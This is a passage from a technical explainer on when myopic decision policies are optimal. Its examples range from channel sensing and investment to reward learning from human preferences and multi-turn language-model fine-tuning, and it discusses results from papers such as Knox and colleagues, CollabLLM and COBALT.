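while holding cash gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Cash is better because it leaves the investor with more money when the good opportunity comes. An investor with logarithmic utility puts 25% in the share whether or not they consider the second period, since its expected contribution is 0.5 × log 2 in any case.

If returns in different periods were independent, an investor who maximises expected wealth could also choose investments one period at a time, because the expected product of the growth factors would equal the product of their expected values. In 1968 Mossin studied when one-period investment choices are optimal, and in 1971 Hakansson extended the analysis to dependent returns.

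The result for logarithmic utility also has limits. If the investor adds part of a salary to the account each period, final wealth is no longer a simple product, so its logarithm doesn't split into one term per period.

### Choosing a radio channel

In the cases so far, the reward and a simple fact about the transitions are enough to find a suitable potential. In some results from research on wireless communication, the myopic choice is instead optimal because of how the reward, the transitions and the discount factor combine.

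In *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008) consider a user who can check one of several channels in each time slot. If the channel is good, the user transmits and receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the user doesn't transmit and gets nothing. A good channel stays good with probability p₁₁, and a bad one becomes good with probability p₀₁. These probabilities are the same for every channel, and the channels change independently of each other and of the user's actions.

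The user sees only the channels they check, so the problem is partially observed. We can still treat it as a Markov decision process if the state is the user's belief, a list of the probabilities that each channel is good. The myopic choice is the channel most likely to be good. Checking a channel also provides information that may help later, so the myopic choice could be wrong, as it was in the earlier example of guessing demand.

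If good channels are at least as likely as bad ones to be good in the next slot (p₁₁ ≥ p₀₁), the myopic policy is optimal for any number of channels. Under this policy, the user stays on a channel while it is good. When it turns bad, they move it to the end of the list and try the next one. They need to know the initial order of the channels, but not the exact values of p₁₁ and p₀₁.

The proof examines the effect of swapping two neighbouring channels in the user's list. The swap changes the expected total reward by the difference between the channels' probabilities multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on that difference, so even a tiny lead in immediate reward is enough. The general bound for varying maxima required a lead large enough to outweigh any future loss, but here the future loss shrinks in proportion to the lead.

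Ahmad and colleagues still have to show that the number is never negative. They prove this by showing that a user who starts with the worst channel instead of the best, and then follows the usual order, loses at most one reward. They imagine two users who face the same channel conditions, with one starting a place behind the other in the rotation. A user moves on only after finding a bad channel, so the user behind can catch up by finding one extra bad channel. That user loses one reward, and the two then behave identically. In the remaining cases, the user behind also loses at most one reward.

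### A counterexample with four channels

Ahmad and colleagues prove that if bad channels are more likely than good ones to be good in the next slot (p₁₁ < p₀₁), the myopic policy is optimal with up to three channels, or with any number of channels if γ ≤ 1/2. The bound on γ comes from the earlier calculation for varying maxima. When γ ≤ 1/2, one reward now is worth at least as much as equal rewards in all later slots combined.

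They give a counterexample with four channels, γ = 1, p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₀₁ = 0.9. Four slots remain, and the channels are good with probabilities 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The myopic policy has an expected total reward of 2.401863. Checking the 0.98 channel first and then choosing myopically gives 2.402968.

Nearly all the channels are good now, so nearly all of them are about to turn bad. If the user finds a good channel, they get 1 now but can expect only about 1.40 from the remaining three slots. If they find a bad channel, they get nothing now but can expect about 2.50 from the remaining slots, because they know a channel that will be good in the next slot with probability 0.9. A bad result is therefore worth about 0.1 more in total than a good one, and the 0.98 channel is slightly more likely to give a bad result.

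The myopic policy is not exactly optimal in this example, but it loses less than 0.05%. Ahmad and colleagues do not settle whether a counterexample exists when each channel starts with its long-run probability of being good, which would be a more natural starting point than four channels that are almost certainly good.

### How the shape of the reward changes the result

Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, later studied a user who can check k channels at once and transmit on at most m of them. They compare the largest and smallest amounts by which the immediate reward can rise when one checked channel is good instead of bad. For a finite number of slots and p₁₁ ≥ p₀₁, the myopic policy is optimal if γ is at most the smallest amount divided by the largest.

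If the user can transmit on every good channel they find, each one adds exactly 1. The ratio is 1, so the myopic policy is optimal for every discount factor. If the user can transmit on only one channel, a second good channel adds nothing when the first is already good. The condition then becomes

γ ≤ ((1 − p₁₁)/(1 − p₀₁))ᵏ⁻¹.

With p₁₁ = 0.8 and p₀₁ = 0.2, this requires γ ≤ 0.25 when the user checks two channels and γ ≤ 0.0625 when they check three. The channels behave as before, and only the cap on the reward has changed. With a cap, the user has a reason to use a spare check to learn about an uncertain channel, even if another channel is more likely to be good.

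These bounds are sufficient but not always necessary. Liu, Wang and Chen (2011), in *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function*, study rewards that treat all checked channels alike, never fall when a channel becomes more likely to be good, and are linear in each channel's probability. This class includes both the capped and uncapped rewards. When p₁₁ > p₀₁, they find that the myopic policy is optimal for every γ up to 1 if the user checks one channel or all but one. The myopic policy is therefore optimal at any discount factor for a user who checks two of three channels and transmits on one, although the 2013 bound guarantees this only up to 0.25 in the example above.

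If the user checks more than one channel but leaves at least two unchecked, Liu, Wang and Chen also have to limit γ for some rewards. They find that the myopic policy is not optimal in general for the capped reward when the user maximises the average reward over time. It is optimal for the uncapped reward, however many channels the user checks.

In *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels*, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2013) allow channels to have more than two levels of quality. They assume that a better channel now is also likely to be better in the next slot, and that the user can always rank the channels from best to worst. The rewards for different levels must also be far enough apart. The required gaps depend on γ and on how strongly a channel's current quality affects its future quality, so the rewards alone are not enough to check this condition.

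The worked example has six channels with five quality levels, rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and γ = 1. The required gaps between neighbouring rewards are about 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.78, and every actual gap is 1. The conditions hold so easily partly because knowing a channel's current quality has limited value for the future. A channel at the lowest level has a 31% chance of being at the highest level in the next slot, compared with 50% for a channel already there.

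### Using myopic rules to narrow the search

Even when no myopic policy is optimal, myopic policies can show where planning is unnecessary. The tutorial *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives conditions under which two carefully chosen myopic policies bound the optimal policy from above and below.

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to repair a machine or keep running it, without knowing its exact condition. Repair always improves the machine's future condition, which lowers future costs, so if repair also has the lower immediate cost, it is the better long-run choice. The engineer can then compare the two actions again, using a regrouped cost that overstates the future benefit of repair. If running the machine still has the lower cost, it is the better long-run choice. The engineer needs to plan only for beliefs about the machine's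 condition that fall between these two cases.

The optimal policy for a partially observed problem is usually infeasible to compute, so bounding it with two myopic rules can save a great deal of work. The savings depend on how often the two rules agree. The bounds are guaranteed to be correct, but they could be so far apart that they determine the optimal action in very few cases.

### Building renewable capacity as fast as possible

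*Voluntary Renewable Programs* (Fan, Lin and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which myopic choice works. An electricity company sells contracts for renewable power at a higher price. It must spend the revenue in the same year, either on new wind and solar capacity or on running costs. The company wants to add as much capacity as possible over several years, and the myopic policy is to build as much as it can afford each year, up to a final target.

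The reward is the capacity added each year, so the total reward is the final capacity minus the initial capacity. The only reason to build less now would be to end up with more later. Fan and colleagues therefore assume that a company with more capacity this year can always reach at least as much next year as a company with less. They also assume that no policy builds beyond the target.

Under these assumptions, the myopic company always has at least as much capacity as any other company. They start with the same capacity. If the myopic company has at least as much in one year, it can reach at least as much in the next, and it builds as much as it can. It therefore also reaches the target in the fewest years.

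The assumption about capacity can fail because adding renewable power makes the grid cleaner, which reduces what customers will pay for a green contract. Adding power also raises running costs. For example, suppose a company can build up to 6 units in the first year. If it builds all 6, it can afford only 1 more in the second year, for a total of 7. If it holds back and builds 4, it can afford 5 more, for a total of 9.

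Fan and colleagues checked the assumption in a simulation based on the New England power grid. They calculated that each extra unit of capacity this year raises the capacity the company can reach next year by at least 0.768 units. The assumption only requires this number to be at least zero, so it holds comfortably for this calibration. But the number depends on estimated costs and customer demand, so a company elsewhere would have to repeat the calculation.

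### A start-up that chooses the cheapest progress

*Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a myopic policy does badly. A start-up receives a reward if it reaches a milestone, such as a certain number of users, and nothing if its performance first falls so low that it must close. It chooses among activities that differ in cost, average progress and risk. The myopic policy always chooses the activity with the most average progress per unit of cost. Wang reports that this policy can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, measured against the milestone reward.

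For example, a firm may have two activities that each advance it by 1 unit a month on average. The cheap activity costs 1 a month and its progress has a variance of 10, while the steady activity costs 2 a month and has a variance of 1. The firm is now at level 1, closes if it falls to level 0, and reaches its milestone at level 10. In Wang's model, where progress follows a random walk in continuous time, the firm reaches the milestone with a probability of about 21% if it uses only the cheap activity and 86% if it uses only the steady one.

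With a milestone reward of 100, the expected payoff after costs is about 20 for the cheap activity and 71 for the steady one. Raising the reward to 1,000 increases the difference from about 51 to about 641, because the value of surviving rises with the reward while the extra cost of the steady activity stays the same.

Wang finds that if the reward is large compared with the cost of reaching the milestone, the firm should use safer but less cost-effective activities when it is near the level at which it closes. As it approaches the milestone, it should switch to riskier, more cost-effective ones.

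Ranking activities by cost-effectiveness values every unit of progress equally, as the shop did with leftover stock. This works for the shop because every leftover unit saves it the price of a new one. For the start-up, though, a unit of progress is worth far more at level 1, where it may keep the firm from failing, than at level 9.

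## Rewards learned from human preferences

People's judgments are one possible source of A*. Researchers often collect them by showing someone two short recordings of an agent's behaviour and asking which is better. One algorithm fits a reward function to the answers, and another trains an agent to maximise it. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Depending on how people compare the recordings, the fitted function may be an estimate of A*, even though its designers call it a reward.

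### Fitting a function to comparisons

Each recording shows a segment, which is a short run of states and actions. The two segments in a pair usually have the same length. To learn from the answers, the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for how likely people are to prefer one segment to another. The standard model uses the partial return, the sum of the rewards within a segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(Σr(first) − Σr(second)),

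where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

The algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the answers it has collected as probable as possible. For example, if 73% of people prefer the first segment of a pair, the best fit for that pair gives the first segment a total reward 1 higher than the second's.

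### Judging rewards or judging decisions

A segment's partial return doesn't depend on where the agent ends up. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task that has a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps in the wrong direction. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although most people would probably prefer the first.

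They propose a model based on regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so the model is

P(first preferred) = logistic(ΣA*(first) − ΣA*(second)).

Each step in the wrong direction lowers a segment's sum by 2, because the agent must later undo it. The sums are therefore 0 and −4, and the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the segment that approaches the goal.

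The two models can make opposite predictions. In state 1 of the two-state example, taking gives an immediate reward of 2 and waiting gives 0, so the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people prefer to see the agent take. But taking has an A* of −2.5 and waiting has an A* of 0, so the regret model predicts that 92% prefer to see it wait.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons of every possible pair reveal the optimal policies if people judge by regret, but may not if they judge by partial return. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the prize is above 10. People who always prefer the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show which action is better.

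People who judge by regret prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even if they see it lose. Their answers identify the better action, but only if they prefer a sensible gamble that lost 10 to a safe choice that lost nothing.

### Learning an advantage and calling it a reward

Both models add up a function g(s,a) along each segment and compare the totals. g is the reward in the partial-return model and A* in the regret model. The standard procedure finds the g that best explains people's answers, so if people judge by regret, it learns an estimate of A*, as Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

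In the two-state example, suppose 92% of people prefer waiting to taking. The best fit then gives waiting a value 2.5 higher than taking. A designer who treats this value as a reward will believe that waiting has an immediate reward 2.5 higher than taking, when its immediate reward is 2 lower and it leads to a reward of 5.

With the exact A*, this mistake doesn't affect which policies are optimal, because the maximum is 0 in every state. But the learned function may have a different maximum. Some of the error comes from limited data, but even unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments leave one constant undetermined. If we add c to g at every step, the totals of two three-step segments both rise by 3c and their difference stays the same. A*, A* + 1 and A* − 5 all fit the answers equally well, so the algorithm's output is an arbitrary one of them.

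The ambiguity is larger if every comparison is between two single actions in the same state. Each state can then have its own constant, because no comparison links the actions in one state to those in another.

### How a constant can trap the agent

To see the harm, add to state 1 an action "stay" that gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent there. Staying once and then acting optimally has a value of 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the A* of staying is 4.05 − 4.5 = −0.45. Now suppose the algorithm learns A* + 1 instead of A*.

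| Action | A* | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| take | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| wait | 0 | 1 |
| stay | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| collect (state 2) | 0 | 1 |
| leave (state 2) | −4 | −3 |

A myopic agent still waits and then collects, because adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. But an agent that treats these values as rewards and plans ahead with γ = 0.9 expects 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 from waiting and then collecting, and 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5 from staying forever, so it stays forever and never earns anything in the original task.

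For any constant c, staying forever is worth 10(c − 0.45) and finishing the task is worth 1.9c, so staying is better when c is above about 0.56. If c is below about −2.8, the planning agent takes the reward of 2 because doing so ends the task a step sooner.

An agent that plans less far ahead is less sensitive to a positive constant c. If it plans with discount factor γ′, staying forever is optimal only when c exceeds 0.45/γ′². This threshold is 0.45 when γ′ = 1 and 1.8 when γ′ = 0.5, and it grows without limit as γ′ approaches 0.

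An algorithm can avoid the problem by fitting a reward function through the regret model. For each candidate reward, it computes A* and checks how well A* explains the answers. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are optimal, and therefore which answers the model predicts, so the data can rule out a harmful constant. But the algorithm needs new optimal values whenever it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) approximated these values using a fixed set of policies prepared in advance.

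### Experiments in small grids

In 2023, Knox and colleagues tested what happens when an agent uses a learned advantage as its reward. They generated random grid worlds in which an agent moves between cells and may reach good or bad end states. A program compared segments using the regret model, and the researchers fitted a function to the results with the standard procedure. They then compared a myopic agent, which picks the action with the highest learned value, with an agent that plans ahead using the same values as rewards.

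In 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues subtracted each state's maximum learned value from all the values in that state, which made every maximum 0. The two agents then performed equally well, as the constant-maximum theorem predicts. Knox and colleagues don't recommend this correction in practice. It can change the optimal policies if people judge by partial return, and if a designer is confident that people judge by regret, choosing actions myopically is simpler.

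Another remedy is to include segments that continue after the task ends, with the reward for each extra step fixed at 0. Suppose the agent takes, then remains in the absorbing state in one segment, and stays, then waits in another. Adding a constant c to the learned values raises the first total by c and the second by 2c. This changes the predicted preference, so the comparisons now contain information about c.

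They tested this in 30 grids with segments of three steps. In one condition, segments could run past the end of the task. In the other, the program discarded any segment that ended early and drew a new one. Including the extra steps significantly improved the planning agent's performance with every training set except the smallest, which had 300 comparisons. This gain is listed under the myopic agent in one figure caption, but under the planning agent in the main text and an appendix. The extra steps moved the state maxima closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

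The remaining errors can bias the planning agent towards or against ending the task. Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of this bias from the best loop, which is the segment with the highest total learned value that starts and ends in the same state. If this total is positive, an agent that doesn't discount can collect it repeatedly, so it never ends the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the task. In the example with "stay", the loop's total is c − 0.45, which explains why the threshold is 0.45 when γ′ = 1.

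The planning agent should therefore do worse than the myopic one when its bias conflicts with the task, and may do better when its bias helps. To test this, the researchers used 90 grids of at most five cells by two. In a third of them, the best policy was to keep moving forever. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the simulated answers contained noise, giving 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these differences went in the predicted direction. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

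The bias therefore rarely mattered in these grids, but it determined almost every difference that did occur. No one yet knows what determines the value of the best loop, so a designer can't easily tell in advance whether a learned function will make the agent avoid the end of a task or rush towards it.

In a further experiment on 100 grids, Q-learning learned fastest with the exact A* as its reward, more slowly with an A* learned from 100,000 comparisons, and slowest with the original reward. This suggests that a learned advantage can guide an agent much as A* does. However, the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantages they already knew would lead to good policies, which may have favoured those rewards over the original.

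All these experiments used synthetic preferences and small tasks, with at most 150 cells. They show what the standard procedure does if people judge by regret, but not whether they do.

### Rewards from people watching the agent

Human trainers can also give rewards directly, without comparing segments. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studies how far ahead an agent should plan when it learns from such rewards. It builds on TAMER, a system Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts.

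TAMER spreads each reward a person gives over the agent's recent actions to allow for the person's reaction time. It learns to predict the reward for each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. This sets the discount factor γ to 0 and treats the person's reward as a judgment of the action, including any later effects the person has considered.

Other researchers had also used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, although values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward function. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.13 of its full value.

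Knox and Stone attribute this pattern to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. They examined records from 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward.

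A positive skew can have the same effect as adding a positive constant to A*. An agent that plans far ahead may then repeat a rewarding loop instead of finishing the task, as the simulated bicycle did. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. For example, a loop with a reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99, which may exceed the highest return the agent can get by reaching the goal.

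In the hill-climbing task, an agent maximised each of the 19 reward functions learned from the trainers, using different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Performance was best at low discount factors. But the trainers had taught a myopic agent, so they may have adapted their rewards to it.

The next experiment addressed this by having people train agents that already used the discount factor under test. The agents had to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Agents succeeded less often as the discount factor γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not.

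The trainers seemed to adapt to the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, all of them gave more positive than negative reward, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more negative reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned reward functions contained a loop with positive total reward, so an agent maximising undiscounted reward would never have finished.

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the run. After this change, adding a constant to every reward could no longer change the optimal policies when the discount factor γ was below 1. With 107 trainers, agents now performed about equally well at every γ below 1, and the highest success rate was at 0.99.

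Planning ahead also helped when the environment changed. Among agents that had learned to reach the goal, nine of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 still reached it after their usual route was blocked. Only one of the 14 trained with γ = 0.9 did, and none trained with γ = 0 or 0.7. A reward for following a particular route, like a stored table of A*, becomes unreliable when the environment changes.

These results depended on an algorithm that updated the value of every cell many times per step. When the researchers used one that concentrated its updates on cells near the agent, the agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, up from 70. They suspect that positive rewards made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, so the agent kept returning to them. Making a task continue forever may therefore not be enough in large environments, where an agent can't update every state.

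### Whether people judge by regret

The main evidence for the regret model comes from a 2022 human study by Knox and colleagues. Participants learned to control a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and a small negative amount for ordinary moves that depended on the road. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

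Each model was tested on answers it had not been fitted to. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, where lower is better. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but it still left most of the variation in answers unexplained.

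Other results from the study favour the regret model. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the agent's position more. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with training sets of about 18 to 91 comparisons, while both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which produced policies worse than random behaviour without it.

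Because the van's moves had predictable results, the study can't distinguish regret from the change in expected return. The change in expected return compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment and includes the rewards it received. The two measures give the same ranking when outcomes are certain but differ when chance is involved, so *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate models.

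In the earlier variant of the two-state example where waiting succeeds with probability 0.8, waiting is optimal, so its regret is 0 whether it succeeds or fails. But the change in expected return equals the shaped reward, which was 0.9 for a success and −3.6 for a failure. Someone who judges by the change in expected return will therefore strongly prefer a successful wait to a failed one, while someone who judges by regret will be indifferent. The delivery study can't show which measure better describes how people judge.

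*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes another model, bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the value that the person believes, possibly wrongly, the final state to have. If the person gives every final state a value of 0, the model reduces to partial return. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can therefore also learn from people who judge by partial return. A learner that assumes such people judge by advantage may infer a reward function that conflicts with their goals.

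In the two-state example, people who judge by partial return prefer taking to waiting, because taking gives 2 more immediately. If a designer interprets their answers as advantages and builds a myopic agent, the agent will take the 2 and miss the 5. If the designer correctly interprets the answers as rewards and builds an agent that plans ahead, the agent will wait, provided that the learned function has a suitable constant. Using a learned function myopically avoids the problem of the constant, but only works if people have already taken the future into account in their answers.

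People's judgments may also depend on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make participants' answers fit a chosen preference model without changing what the participants wanted the agent to achieve. When participants saw the computed regret or partial return of each segment, their answers closely followed that measure. This method is impractical because computing either measure requires the reward function that researchers want to learn. Training people to apply either model also worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings.

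These results make it harder to treat regret as a fixed feature of human judgment, but they also suggest that designers can encourage people to judge the way their algorithm assumes. In a follow-up experiment, however, participants had to learn a model in one task and apply it in another, and for one of the models the training had no detectable effect on their answers in the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring.

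## Treating language-model training as a bandit problem

Developers of language models collect the same kind of comparison, but between two replies to a prompt instead of two recordings. They fit a score to people's choices and train the model to write replies that score highly. The usual set-up is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the whole reply is the action and the learned score is the reward.

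The bandit description is exact if the exchange ends after one response, because there are no later rewards to ignore. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) study the simplest case, where training uses a single question and each response is either right or wrong. Although the number of possible responses is enormous, all three small models they trained learned to answer the training question correctly every time, from one sampled response per round.

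Treating training as a bandit problem also makes it less sensitive to how people use a rating scale. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, consider ratings that distort the true reward but preserve its order on average, for example by squaring it. With such ratings, the best response to a single prompt still has the highest average rating, but the best sequence of responses over several turns may not have the highest total. For example, two replies worth 0.6 each total 1.2, while replies worth 1 and 0 total 1. Squaring the rewards lowers the first total to 0.72 and leaves the second at 1.

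### Tokens and turns

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing a single response is therefore also a Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The reward is 0 until the last token, when it is the score for the whole response.

With γ = 1, maximising the return over tokens is the same as choosing the response with the highest score. Setting γ to 0 would make no sense, because at every position except the last, the return would be zero whichever token was chosen. Even γ = 0.99 would reduce the weight of the score to about 0.00004 for a token 1,000 places from the end.

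Knox and colleagues treat token-by-token generation as a search for a high-scoring response, not as planning ahead in the conversation. The user sees only the finished response and then replies, so whether a myopic choice is optimal depends on what happens across the turns of the conversation.

### An unexplained discount factor

Developers used γ = 0 to train several early conversational models, including ChatGPT and Sparrow (both from 2022), although people have multi-turn conversations with them. In 2023, Knox and colleagues called this decision unexplained.

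The data couldn't have justified any other value of γ either. People compared single responses, and the partial return of a one-step segment is its reward, so the fitted function is the same for every γ. If that function is a reward, someone has to choose γ afterwards, and the choice can change the optimal policy.

Knox and colleagues propose interpreting the score as an estimate of the optimal advantage function, A*, which is correct if people judge by regret. In that case, setting γ to 0 loses nothing, and developers can keep the same code. The comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it doesn't affect how responses to that prompt rank.

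Under this reading, the raters do the looking ahead. They have to anticipate how the user will react to each response, assume the model will reply as well as possible from then on, and judge the response by its effect on the whole conversation. The human evidence for the regret model comes from the delivery game, where participants had learned the rules and could see where the van was going. That evidence doesn't show whether people rate a chatbot's replies this way.

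### Whether to ask or answer

A clarifying question is a good test of the assumption. Suppose a user wants a conclusion for an article but doesn't say what tone it should have. If the model guesses, its draft suits the user with probability 0.6, and otherwise the user leaves. If the model asks about the tone first, the user gets nothing now but is guaranteed a suitable draft on the next turn.

If a suitable draft is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. The regret model predicts that 57% of raters prefer the question. If raters consider only what the user gets from this reply, 65% prefer the draft. Training on their preferences with γ = 0 teaches the language model to guess.

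Even a rater who tries to look ahead may find it hard to judge whether asking is better than guessing. Suppose the user stays after an unsuitable draft and explains what was wrong. Guessing is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, minus 0.4 times the cost of reading a bad draft. Asking is better only if that cost exceeds 0.15, and a rater can hardly know whether it does.

The value of asking also depends on how well the model uses the answer. In the original version, where a dissatisfied user leaves, asking is worth less than guessing if the model makes good use of the answer less than two thirds of the time. But A* is calculated as if all later replies were optimal, so a rater who judges by regret would still favour the question.

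### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

The article's example is adapted from *CollabLLM*, in which Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that single-turn rewards make models answer passively when they should find out what the user wants. They instead estimate a response's effect by simulation. A second language model plays the user for a few more turns, and the response receives the average score of the resulting conversations.

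That score is close to an action value, but it differs from Q* because the later replies come from the current model rather than an optimal one. A question therefore scores well only if the current model can use the answer. Summing the score over turns would count later benefits repeatedly, as summing Q* would. Some of Wu and colleagues' training methods avoid this by ranking alternative responses at the same point in a conversation. This use of the score is myopic because it considers one turn at a time, although the score itself includes later benefits.

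The score combines task success, a length penalty and another language model's rating of how interactive the conversation is. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results with simulated users for one of the four trained versions.

| Task and measure | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 35.0 | 36.8 |
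| Programming, % of programs passing | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, % correct | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The average relative improvement is about 18%, but the absolute gains are only 2 to 4 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing. Training rewarded interactivity directly, so a large increase is less surprising.

The most relevant experiment varied the number of future turns simulated. With none, the reward has the same components but depends only on the immediate response. In document editing, rewards based on one to three simulated future turns led to better results than immediate rewards on text similarity, length and interactivity. This comes close to a controlled test of myopic training, although it covers one task and uses simulated users.

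The full method also helped real users. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the alternatives, and people spent 10.4% less time.

### Writing and repairing programs

Programming looks better suited to being treated as a bandit problem, because tests can score each program as soon as the model writes it. In multi-turn code generation, a model receives a problem, writes a program, sees the results of public tests and tries again. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

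In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) train a model to write code using immediate rewards alone. Their method, μCode, lets the model attempt each problem over several turns and trains a second model, the verifier, to recognise correct programs. The first model then learns to write the program that the verifier rates highest, whatever it has tried so far, and the process repeats.

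The main baseline, Multi-STaR, trains a model to imitate runs that ended in a correct program. With a model of 1 billion parameters and up to three turns, μCode solved 37.9% of the problems in MBPP and 35.4% in HumanEval, two collections of Python exercises. Multi-STaR solved 36.7% and 33.5%. But the same model without further training solved 38.9% of MBPP, more than either trained version. With 8 billion parameters, μCode scored 4.6 points higher than Multi-STaR on MBPP and 1.9 points lower on HumanEval. None of the baselines maximised a long-run return, so the comparison can't show whether ignoring later turns hurts performance.

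In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly reduce training to a contextual bandit problem. A reference model first makes 16 series of attempts at each programming problem, each up to three turns long. They keep only series that contain at least one correct program, discard the easiest problems and cut the remaining series into partial histories. During training, the model sees one of these histories, writes the next program and receives a reward for that program alone.

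They tested two models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of 175 recent competition problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct by the last of several revisions. The middle row gives results for ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts.

| Training | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 32.3 |
| First attempts only | 27.7 | 34.7 |
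| COBALT | 31.7 | 38.5 |

COBALT improved the two models by 9.0 and 6.2 points. Training on first attempts accounted for 5.0 and 2.4 of those points, so learning to revise added about 4 points for each model.

Chen and colleagues compare COBALT with training on complete runs, using two results for Qwen3 8B from *Beyond Binary* (2026), which models the task as a Markov decision process. After three revisions, the *Beyond Binary* models scored 30.5 and 33.1, while COBALT scored 34.9. On the first attempt, COBALT scored lower, with 26.8 against 28.4 and 29.1. The projects used different training problems and settings, and Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to their method.

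COBALT's practical attraction is that it takes less compute to train. They estimate that it needs about 17 seconds per training example on four processors, compared with 27 seconds on eight for one of the alternatives. The estimate excludes the time it takes to collect the histories.

### What one-step recoverability requires

Both projects justify the reduction with a property they call one-step recoverability. Jain and colleagues define it as A* never exceeding 1. Every problem meets this condition, because A* never exceeds 0. Chen and colleagues give the range of A* as −1 to 0.

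Even the corrected condition doesn't make the myopic choice optimal. If we divide all the rewards in the two-state example by 5, taking gives 0.4, collecting gives 1 and leaving gives 0.2. A* is then −0.5 for taking, −0.8 for leaving and 0 for the other two actions, which satisfies the condition. A myopic agent still takes the 0.4, even though waiting is worth 0.9.

The condition only limits how much a single mistake can reduce the achievable total reward. It holds whenever no reward is negative and the total reward in a run is at most 1, because Q* is then at least 0 and V* is at most 1. A programming task with such rewards would count as one-step recoverable even if one failed attempt made success impossible.

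Limiting how much loss a mistake can cause does matter for imitation. Jain and colleagues show that, with this limit, a model that copies an expert with a small error ε at each turn has a loss over T turns proportional to εT. Without the limit, one mistake could spoil every later turn, and the loss could grow in proportion to εT².

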